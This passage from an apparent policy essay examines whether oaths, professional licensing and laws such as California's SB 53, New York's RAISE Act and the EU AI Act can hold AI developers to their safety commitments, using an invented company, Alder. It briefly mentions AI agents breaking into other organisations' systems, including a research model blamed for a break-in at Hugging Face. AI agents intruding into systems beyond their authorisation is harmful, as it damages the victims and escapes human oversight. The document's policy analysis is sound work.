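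The answers also show only what people said they would do. The researchers had tried interviews first, but people could not recall ethical decisions they had made at work or were uncomfortable discussing them. Respondents can say they would stay late instead of taking confidential data home without having to do it. Developers under pressure at work might behave worse than their answers suggest, so a code that does not change their answers seems unlikely to change their behavior much. But a code could also have more effect at work than in a questionnaire, because an employee can cite it when refusing a manager.

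One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. The 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards all declined to write such software, while some of the others were willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than principles do. This is worth testing properly, since students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. The researchers also recount that Volkswagen engineers objected to management about the software but did not go to the authorities. A general promise to behave ethically might not have changed that, but a duty to report would at least have applied to their situation.

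In NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, Murphy-Hill still calls it admirable to keep a code up to date, but asks what else the profession can do. Seven years later, *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) still described the effectiveness of such codes as underexplored. Developers' conduct does leave room for improvement. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. People usually make themselves sound better in surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

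Developers now delegate much of their work to coding agents, AI programs that write and change software, and give these agents ethical rules. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 instruction files for such agents. The files that dealt with ethics used concrete rules, which fits the finding from the tax game that specific wording works best, at least for people. But the rules mainly protect other developers and software maintainers, not the public, and whether agents follow them remains untested. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) asks whether developers notice fewer ethical problems when an agent does the work. If so, an oath would become less useful, because people cannot refuse or report something they have not noticed.

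### From the experiments to an AI company

These findings apply best to honest reporting. Before each release, somebody at Alder, the invented developer, has to report how well the filter blocked dangerous requests in tests. There is a correct answer, as there was in the tax game. Just before that person submits the figures, Alder could ask them to type a declaration that the figures include every test and every failure. Judging by the tax game, this might slightly reduce false reports, and it would take almost no time or money. Such a declaration is very different from the oaths proposed for AI engineers, which are mostly about serving humanity.

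A promise to serve humanity leaves far more room for interpretation than a promise to report one's income. The players knew exactly what they had earned, and an adviser could work out that €8,200 was enough for an €8,000 car. At Alder, people may honestly disagree about whether to release a model whose security needs another five months. An engineer who wants to launch can tell herself that the public is better off if Alder launches before a less careful rival, and she may be right. If oaths work mainly by making excuses harder, as Zickfeld and colleagues suggest, an oath to advance the common good should do little here, because her excuse also appeals to the common good.

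The sacrifices were also small. The players gave up a few pence, and the Dutch advisers earned no commission on the loan, although selling it could help them meet targets or win promotion. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo believed that refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms would cost him most of his family's wealth. In the tax game, people who had earned more were hardly any less honest, but nobody earned more than £1.02. These experiments cannot show whether large rewards would overwhelm an oath or whether people would take a promise more seriously when more depends on it.

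Finally, players in the tax game acted alone, while engineers work in teams whose members depend on each other. The best evidence on how loyalty affects an oath comes from an earlier paper by Zickfeld and four colleagues, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023), which reports seven experiments with 7,566 participants in total. In most of the experiments, participants reported a private die roll or which of several shapes they had secretly picked, and some answers paid more than others. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could tell when a group reported more high-paying answers than expected by chance. Some participants took an oath, some had a partner who shared the proceeds, some had both, and some had neither.

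Among people without a partner, those who took the oath lied a little less. People with both a partner and the oath lied about as much as people with neither, though slightly less than people who had a partner but had not taken the oath. The results varied, and two of the seven experiments found a clear benefit from the oath even with a partner. In some of the experiments, the partners knew each other only from an online chat of up to three minutes, in which they chose a name for their group. Colleagues who have spent years on a model and own shares in the company that will sell it presumably feel much more loyalty to each other.

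The 2023 paper cites two earlier experiments by others, which had mixed results on oaths in groups. In one, an oath worked about as well on pairs as on individuals. In the other, groups of three cheated slightly less under oath, but the oath had a weaker effect when members were rewarded only if all three reported the same result. A company whose staff all profit from the same launch is more like the second experiment.

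Supporters of a professional oath hope that loyalty will instead help people keep it, because colleagues who have sworn the same oath will back each other up. The seven experiments do not test this, because participants who took the oath did not know whether their partner had also taken it. Engineers who swear together before witnesses would know who had promised what.

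## Oaths backed by discipline in medicine, engineering and banking

Doctors and engineers often take an oath together at graduation, as supporters of an AI oath would like developers to do. But both professions also have bodies that decide who may practise and can punish misconduct. In the Netherlands, everyone who works in a bank takes a newer oath and can face similar discipline for breaking it. Bank staff resemble AI developers more than doctors do, because they have varied backgrounds and mostly carry out the policies of large companies.

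### What stands behind the doctor's oath

New doctors who swear an oath have spent years at an accredited medical school, and they still need a licence to practise. If they later harm a patient through carelessness, the patient can sue for malpractice. A licensing board can also stop them from practising, even if no patient sues. Training matters as much as punishment, because an incompetent doctor can do harm while trying to keep the oath.

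The Hippocratic oath was more than two thousand years old before American medicine adopted most of its licensing and training requirements. In the mid-1800s, according to the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and carried on. Patients responded with a wave of lawsuits, which seem to have done more to raise standards than the oath had. Doctors then campaigned for compulsory licences to win back public trust, and medical schools introduced longer courses, basic science and demanding entrance exams.

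Malpractice law generally judges doctors by customary care, meaning what competent doctors would do in the same situation. Courts rely on other doctors to say what that is. The standard also helps doctors resist their employers. Sharma points out that a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would require substandard care. Any replacement would face the same rule. An engineer at Alder, the hypothetical AI developer, would not get this protection from an oath alone.

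New York's medical licensing board can revoke, suspend or restrict a licence, impose a fine or order more training. But Sharma acknowledges that American boards are often short of staff and money, that they cannot monitor what doctors do, and that the public tends to see them as slow, secretive and lenient.

In 1976 a British court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of forging prescriptions to obtain a painkiller to which he was addicted. The General Medical Council sent him a warning and let him keep practising. A public inquiry later found that he had killed 215 patients, and it criticised the council for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients'. The council could not have known in 1976 that Shipman was a murderer, but it had the power to remove him for a serious offence and chose not to.

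Doctors have also helped to weaken the standards that courts apply to them. Sharma describes how American doctors, under pressure from insurers and lawsuits, turned to state legislatures. The legislatures capped the damages patients could win and wrote medical guidelines into law. Patients could not challenge these guidelines as inadequate, even after they went out of date.

### The engineer's ring and the engineer's licence

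Canadian engineers have had their own ceremony since 1925. Rudyard Kipling wrote the text at the request of a group of engineers. Graduates promise, among other things, not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass, and receive a plain ring to wear on the little finger of their working hand. The ring touches the paper as they draw or sign, which may remind them of the promise. But the ceremony does not entitle anyone to practise. Provincial regulators issue licences, enforce a code of ethics and can take a licence away.

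The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States begins with a duty to hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Most of the oaths proposed for AI developers include no such duty.

Licensed engineers also put their seal on designs they approve, which makes it harder to blame the rest of the team. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. After a late design change, the lower walkway hung from the upper one instead of from the roof, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Sharma recounts that the main engineer approved the change without checking it properly, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The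 engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers ruled instead that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri revoked two engineers' licences.

Most American engineers never use a seal. Nearly every state has an industrial exemption, which lets companies employ unlicensed engineers to design their own products. This is convenient for manufacturers, who are liable for their products anyway, but it means an employee can't cite a licence as a reason to refuse unsafe work. In September 2018, gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. The gas company's plan for replacing a pipe did not account for pressure sensors on the old one. When workers disconnected the old pipe, the sensors detected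 falling pressure and the system pushed in more gas. No licensed engineer had to approve the plan, because the state exempted utilities. Massachusetts ended that exemption for gas work within months.

Sharma lists every form of engineering "from civil to electrical" among the fields that already work the way she wants AI engineering to work. This is an overstatement because of the exemption from licensing, and a similar exemption for AI would leave out almost everyone at Anthropic or OpenAI. Software engineers have shown little interest in licences they do not need. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

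### An oath for every Dutch bank employee

The Dutch banker's oath began as a response to the financial crisis. Public trust in Dutch banks fell from 53 percent in 2009 to 26 percent in 2014, according to figures in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024), which the disciplinary body for bank staff commissioned from the University of Groningen and a research firm. A committee set up by the banks had recommended in 2009 that bank directors make a moral declaration. The oath became a legal duty for senior people in 2013 and for all bank staff in 2015, when the law also required banks to place their staff under a disciplinary scheme.

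The government first proposed a narrower group, but the banking association asked it to include everyone. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, warned that an oath for so many different people could become routine.

The scheme backs the oath with a code of conduct and a procedure for enforcing it. Anyone can report a bank employee to an independent foundation, whose general director investigates and can drop the matter, offer a settlement or take a complaint to a disciplinary committee. The committee can order training, issue a reprimand, fine the employee up to €25,000 or ban them from banking for up to three years. Banks can check a confidential register of penalties before they hire.

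Between 2015 and 2023, the foundation received 1,296 reports, 391 of them from banks. Herregodts and colleagues estimated that each of the nearly 70,000 employees had about a 0.26 percent chance of being reported in a given year. The general director rejected most reports, especially those from the public, and the committee issued 214 rulings. Seventy-six of the rulings concerned copying customers' signatures and ended in bans.

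Herregodts and colleagues examined 141 other rulings. The most common offence, with 42 cases, was looking up customers' accounts without a business reason. Others involved theft, sharing confidential data and false mileage claims. The committee upheld 131 of the complaints at least in part and imposed 101 bans, some of them suspended. The bans ranged from two weeks to three years, but about two thirds lasted six months or less.

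The committee therefore does enforce the oath with real penalties. But in 114 of the 141 cases, the employee had already left the bank. Cases that the committee decided in 2023 without an appeal took an average of 618 days from report to decision. By then, a ban mainly keeps someone from returning to banking, and Dutch financial companies already share a separate warning list that records the more serious offenders sooner.

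### Discipline for staff, but not for policy

The crisis had raised doubts about how banks treated their customers, but the disciplinary committee's chair told Herregodts and colleagues that the committee almost never receives cases about whether an employee properly weighed the customer's interests against the bank's. Most cases are about plain misconduct, often apparently by staff who deal directly with customers. One exception came in 2022, when the committee issued three related rulings on whether the people responsible had ethically weighed a proposal for a chief executive's pay.

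The procedure helps to explain this pattern, because about 95 percent of the complaints that reach the committee start with a report from a bank. A bank has good reason to report someone who stole from it, but little reason to report an adviser who put its loans first, as many advisers did in the experiment with disguised customers. Reporting also varies among the four largest banks, one of which had made 215 reports and another five.

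The scheme also hears complaints only against individuals. In 2018, about 220 people filed reports after the press covered a bank's criminal fine for breaking anti-money-laundering law. They were angry about the bank's conduct, but the foundation could act only against particular employees. A University of Amsterdam project page lists an article by the legal scholar J. E. Soeharno whose title calls for disciplining banks instead of bankers. The foundation's general director told Herregodts and colleagues that disciplining banks was worth considering, because in larger cases many people contribute to a failure and no single person is clearly responsible.

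Most of the bankers interviewed disagreed. Regulators already supervise bank policy, far more closely than before the crisis, so a disciplinary committee might condemn something that a regulator had accepted. Some also thought it useful to remove dishonest people from the industry. These are fair points, but they support a much more modest scheme than the one that was supposed to change the culture of banking. A similar scheme at Alder would punish an engineer who read users' private conversations. It would probably not apply to the decision to release a model without adequate security, because that would be company policy.

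Bank staff seem to approve of the scheme without knowing much about it. Herregodts and colleagues received questionnaire answers from several hundred of them. Seventy percent thought it good that the scheme exists, and 65 percent thought it contributes to honest and careful work, but half did not know what it involves and 74 percent were unfamiliar with its rulings. The banks chose which departments to survey, so these figures are only a rough guide. Other researchers surveyed bank employees and clients in the oath's early days and found little trust in it or knowledge of it, with employees particularly opposed.

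The Dutch central bank (DNB) reached a similar conclusion in its 2021 survey of financial institutions. DNB's *How to bring the professional oath to life in daily practice* reports that the institutions put great effort into the ceremony, but that the oath did not seem to feature explicitly in daily work afterwards. Participants at a later seminar suggested repeating the oath every five years, inviting customers as witnesses, spelling out the specific conduct it requires in each job, and putting reminders in the rooms where people make decisions. The experiments on honesty oaths give some support to specific wording and timely reminders.

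None of this shows whether the oath made bankers more honest, since all of them had to swear it. The Dutch banking association's public guide, *Inzicht in banken* (NVB, 2025), nevertheless cites the oath as a promise by all bank employees to put customers first. Few countries have copied the system. Australia has a banker's oath without a disciplinary tribunal, and Belgium introduced discipline for bankers in 2024. Discipline also needs safeguards for the accused. *How to Behave Like a Good Banker?* (Laaper and Busch, 2021) examines whether Dutch bank employees have the right to a fair trial and whether the committee is independent.

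In 2009, students at Harvard Business School responded to the same crisis by writing the MBA Oath, a voluntary promise that commits managers to act with integrity and not to advance their own interests at the expense of their company or society. Thousands of students at Harvard and elsewhere signed it. But nobody needs a licence to manage a company, and no board hears complaints against signatories. The Dutch scheme at least makes it harder for someone who has stolen from one bank to get a job at another.

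### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Sharma wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession. Her proposal goes well beyond the Dutch scheme, which subjects people in an existing job to discipline but does not test their competence.

| | Dutch bank staff | AI engineers under Sharma's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everyone who works for a bank | People who build commercial AI products |
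| How they qualify | By taking the oath | Accredited education, a test of competence and a licence |
| Who sets the standards | The banking industry | A federal licensing board and professional associations |
| Who judges misconduct | A committee at an independent foundation | The profession's own disciplinary tribunal, perhaps with a separate agency enforcing the standards |
| Heaviest penalty | A ban of up to three years | Loss of the licence |
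| Malpractice liability | Not part of the scheme | Yes, including to people who are not customers |

The licensing board would first decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma would include training a model but leaves open whether collecting the data or testing the model should count. The board could change the definition later and create different grades of licence, as medicine has done with nurse practitioners. The standards would cover technical work as well as ethics, and degree courses would have to teach safety and security.

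She would exempt academic research, open-source work and engineers in research laboratories who are not building systems for the public, though she concedes that such work may need other regulation. Read literally, the exemption could cover research models like the one mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The licence would have to cover powerful research models to address the same dangers as safety frameworks.

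Malpractice liability would create a duty to people who never bought the product. Courts already let some outsiders sue professionals for foreseeable harm, and Sharma notes that a professional cannot escape this duty through a contract with the client. If Alder's engineers carelessly built a medical tool that misdiagnosed patients, the patients could sue the engineers even though only the hospital had dealt with Alder. Employers would probably pay for the malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to order careless work. The disciplinary tribunal could also act in cases that courts would not hear, such as when harm is spread too thinly for any one person to bring a claim.

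Her rule on final approval comes from the Hyatt case. Whoever approves an engineering decision for a product would be responsible for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to the search for dangerous behaviour. This could make refusal much more effective, because an ordinary oath restrains Alder only if enough of its engineers refuse. If no model could go on sale without a licensed engineer's approval, one refusal would stop the release until Alder found another licensed engineer willing to risk their career by approving it. In Sharma's example, Meta could not order its engineers to publish the weights of highly capable models if their profession had forbidden it.

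Sharma restated the proposal in an interview with Fordham University, where she teaches, published on 7 October as *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026). She says a profession would let engineers object to an order "without having to resign". A self-regulating association would set standards, investigate misconduct and protect its members. Her original article mainly discussed harms such as bias and misinformation, and she admits she did not expect AI agents to start breaking into other organisations' systems so soon.

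### Is AI development enough like medicine?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) objected to the case for copying medicine. At least 84 groups had by then published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that medicine's principles work because of conditions that AI development lacks: common aims and a legal duty to put clients first, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong accountability.

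Doctors and patients both broadly want the patient to be healthy. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first, and their companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Sharma's duty to third parties would partly fill this gap by giving the public a legal claim on engineers. But it would not tell an engineer what to do when members of the public have conflicting interests. A model that helps millions of people with their work may also help a few to plan an attack, and there is no single patient whose welfare can settle whether to release it.

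Medicine has also had much longer to learn from its failures. Mittelstadt cites the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on people, and the American research rules of the 1970s, which followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses. Doctors often see the results of a decision quickly, whereas AI developers may never learn whom their system harmed. Sharma counters that other professions were once young too. Accountants and doctors raised their standards after crises, and she expects a professional body to speed up the same process in AI.

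Medicine turns principles into practice through ethics committees, licensing boards and a large stock of earlier cases. The Dutch scheme was meant to build up something similar for banking, with each ruling helping to clarify what the oath requires. Herregodts and colleagues found that this had hardly happened, because the rulings covered obvious misconduct, such as employees spying on customers' accounts. An AI tribunal would need to hear disputed cases about safeguards and releases. Companies would be reluctant to report these, so the tribunal might need the power to open cases itself. The Dutch director has that power but has used it only 35 times.

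Mittelstadt's fourth point, weak accountability, is closer to an argument for licensing than against it. He was criticising principles that nothing enforced, and he accepts that AI could develop stronger professional standards, though he doubts it will be simple. His objections are stronger against an oath alone than against Sharma's full proposal.

### When the experts do not agree

Malpractice law needs an accepted standard of care. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has suggested that courts should treat software developers as professionals, but according to Sharma he is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers, because the field is young and has no consensus on its standards. If a court judges conduct by what competent engineers customarily do, and their practices vary widely, almost anything can pass, potentially even dangerous conduct. For example, some of the safety frameworks that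 METR compared had no conditions for halting development, so an engineer at a company with such a framework could claim to be following an accepted school of thought.

Sharma replies that the lack of standards is the reason to create a profession, because licences and liability would push engineers to agree on some. She adds that other professions also work with incomplete knowledge. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A minimum standard can rule out the worst practice even if it leaves much undecided.

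Her reply is convincing for ordinary products. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients or predicting their illness. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use, partly because developers had made basic errors in building and testing them. Competent people could have agreed that this was bad work, but they are much less likely to agree on how much evidence is needed to show that a frontier model will not pursue dangerous goals.

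Writing good standards also takes time. Sharma's model is the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, for which thousands of experts reviewed research and tested proposals over six years. Frontier developers would release many generations of AI systems in that time. She tells Gosier that professionalisation is "not a quick fix" like passing a licensing law, and that engineers first need an environment where they can meet and share what they know. Her account of how professions grow is sensible, but it means that a licence could not replace the companies' current safety commitments for some years.

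### A profession that looks after itself

Licensing can also benefit people who already have licences. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and the rules are sometimes hard to justify. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, according to a comparison Sharma cites. In AI, high entry requirements could keep newcomers out and favour the largest companies, which can afford to train and insure their staff.

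She takes the problem seriously and proposes several remedies:

- At least half of the board would be people who do not practise AI engineering.
- The government would fund the board properly and open its disciplinary process to the public.
- A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards.
- Competition law would apply to a board that excluded people unfairly, as the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about dentists in North Carolina.

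These remedies address the failures of medical boards quite well. But Sharma also argues that government is too slow, too short of expertise and too open to industry influence to regulate AI by itself. Her remedies rely on the same government to choose and fund the board and to resist pressure from the companies. It might manage this, since overseeing a profession takes less technical knowledge than writing rules for every model, but industry influence would threaten both.

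Licensing has failed in another way in accountancy, one of the professions she wants AI to imitate. Arthur Andersen's licensed accountants approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that paid the firm large fees and collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress then created an outside board to inspect auditors. An AI engineer who approves an employer's model would depend on that employer even more than an auditor depends on a client.

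### Work that moves abroad or to machines

A national licence could push work to countries that do not require one. Sharma tells Gosier that slowing AI down is important, but that the United States will not do it unless rival countries agree, because comparably powerful models are coming out of China. She does not apply this to licences, but a company facing strict licensing at home would have a similar complaint. The risk is smaller if the law covers models sold in the country as well as those built there. A country could require a licensed engineer to approve every model on its market, including foreign ones, much as cities require approved plans for a building regardless of who designed it. That would not control models that people download from abroad or that foreign governments keep for themselves.

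Licensing is harder to apply when AI systems write most of a developer's code. A rule that only licensed people may build AI would mean little if a few of them directed thousands of agents. Sharma's rule on final approval works better here because it holds one person responsible, whether people or AI systems did the work. Structural engineers already seal drawings by unlicensed assistants, but they are supposed to understand those drawings. A licensed AI engineer may be unable to read all the code or explain how the trained model reaches its answers, so the standards would have to set how much checking an approval requires. Otherwise the engineer would repeat the mistake at the Hyatt, where a man approved a change he had not examined because he expected someone else to examine it.

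## When the law can enforce a company's safety promise

A licence for AI engineers is years away, but some laws already apply to AI companies' promises. Most of these laws penalise a company for saying something false or breaking a promise still in force, but they rarely stop it from withdrawing the promise first.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, realises in March that the security for its next model will be late. It deletes its pause commitment and a week later posts the new policy, explaining that its rivals are not waiting. In May the model crosses the capability threshold, and in June Alder releases it with the filter but without the security. Whether anyone can take Alder to court depends on which law they use.

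### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception under its 1983 policy statement, the agency must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

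False statements about the present are the easiest to challenge. If Alder advertised in April that its security was finished, the FTC could compare the claim with the facts. A promise about the future is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. But a promise that Alder made honestly and later regretted was not a lie.

The case is harder still because Alder revised its policy openly, and by June any customer could read that the pause commitment was gone. The FTC has occasionally objected to a change of policy. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, with promising not to share customers' personal information, then rewriting its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it already held. Those customers could not take back the data they had provided. Most of Alder's customers, by contrast,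 can leave, and the people whom a stolen model might endanger may never have been customers.

Vague promises are hard to enforce because if a company promises "appropriate" precautions, the agency has little to disprove. Courts have also been unsympathetic to investors who sue over similar promises. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, which had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive was allegedly violating it. The judges considered such a code aspirational rather than a claim that everyone was following it.

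Statements outside the policy also count, since the FTC looks at the overall impression a company gives. A firm public assurance could outweigh a clause deep in the policy that allows revision. Assurances from Anthropic's staff that its policy was binding are evidence of this kind, but they mostly reached recruits and people who follow AI safety. The FTC would have to show that they mattered to consumers.

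The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order that carries penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid no fine in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of her report in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic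 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands gather evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

### Laws that require a safety framework

California's SB 53 avoids some of these difficulties by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the state does not have to show that any consumer relied on the promise. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses much of the same language. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes its own duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies a way to show that they comply.

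| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What must the company publish? | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Under the code, summaries where needed to manage the risk; regulators get the full framework |
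| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| May it weaken the text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it must still meet the act's own duties |
| Notice of a change | New text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Under the code, updated text to regulators within five business days, with reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
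| Who enforces it? | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Alder probably did not violate SB 53. It published the new policy and a justification within the 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, so "our rivals are not waiting" would be enough. Alder's June release also complied with the policy then in force, but it would have been a violation if Alder had not rewritten the policy until July.

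The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define the "material modification" that triggers the duty to publish. Deleting a pause commitment is surely material, but a company could plausibly call a small change to a threshold a clarification. The 30-day period creates another uncertainty. A company might change its policy internally, release a model and publish the change three weeks later. To defend the release, it would have to argue that the new text already applied. The better reading is that it must comply with the version on its website, because the act requires it to publish and follow the same framework.

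The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that must publish a framework, since that duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A $1 million fine would probably not outweigh what Alder gains by launching on time, but the bad publicity from a lawsuit might.

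The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, creates an office that can write further reporting rules. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Someone injured by Alder's model could still try an ordinary negligence claim, and might cite the deleted promise as evidence that Alder knew which precaution it needed.

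Alder's position is weakest in Europe. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for a model that poses systemic risk, whether or not the company has promised any. If Alder's model falls under the act, the Commission could ask whether releasing it without that security was lawful, even though Alder no longer had a policy against it. If Alder signed the code, it also agreed to proceed only when it judges the systemic risks acceptable, though it largely writes the criteria itself. The public may find all this harder to check than in California. The European rules require companies to disclose to regulators, while California requires them to disclose on their websites, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

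### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. States have kept legislating, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI.

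Two drafts in Congress would override state laws in very different ways:

- In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed to stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
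- In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government power to block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A duty of care would matter a great deal to Alder, because the duty would remain even if a company deleted its promise. Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

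### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one document for legal requirements and another for voluntary commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the act and other legal requirements. It wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy", describing what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, has a similar purpose to Anthropic's compliance framework. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

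The split has practical reasons. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for more severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves the statutory definitions to separate documents. The laws also cover subjects that Anthropic prefers to keep out of its main policy.

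Splitting its promises between documents also gives a company a legal advantage. California can penalise a company for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", but if the company designates a separate document for this purpose, it probably can't be penalised for breaking promises it makes elsewhere. This has some merit, because company lawyers would remove ambitious goals if every one carried a penalty. But it also lets a company put the promises likely to burden it most in the document that is hardest to enforce. Unless the compliance document repeats them, these include Anthropic's promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and OpenAI's additional internal practices.

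The law still applies to a voluntary policy in some ways. According to AGORA's copy, SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside the compliance document. If Anthropic claimed to have met a security goal that it had missed, the state might have a case. The attorney general could also argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is a framework under the act, whatever Anthropic calls it, because the definition covers any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks. That argument is plausible but untested.

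When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that developers would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. It later added that the law ensures companies cannot abandon these commitments "quietly", which is accurate, but they can still abandon them openly. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pause commitment from its voluntary policy and published a long explanation. If Alder's pause commitment had been only in a voluntary policy, the law might not even have required Alder to justify removing it.

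### Directors, shareholders and the people above them

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

This allows directors to pause a model even if shareholders lose money, but it seldom requires them to. Under Delaware law, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. If Alder's board heard from its security team and concluded that a delay would let a more careless rival take the lead, a court would almost certainly not overturn its decision to go ahead.

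Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over the balance. In a private company, they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion if the company were worth $500 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. Anthropic's stock market listing could therefore let a fairly small investor, perhaps even an advocacy group, bring a case, though winning it would be difficult.

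Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct influence, because it can choose a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they could replace directors who went back on a safety commitment. But the trustees did not prevent the removal of the pause commitment, and nobody outside the company can make them act. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

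The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also made promises to state officials in 2025, when it needed them to accept its restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under the restructuring terms, the committee can halt a release, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

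OpenAI cannot withdraw from an agreement with the attorney general as easily as it can revise its Preparedness Framework. If Alder had made its pause commitment in such an agreement, it would have had to ask the state to release it from that commitment before going ahead. The committee still has to decide whether a model is too dangerous, and its members may judge the safeguards good enough.

### What protects an employee

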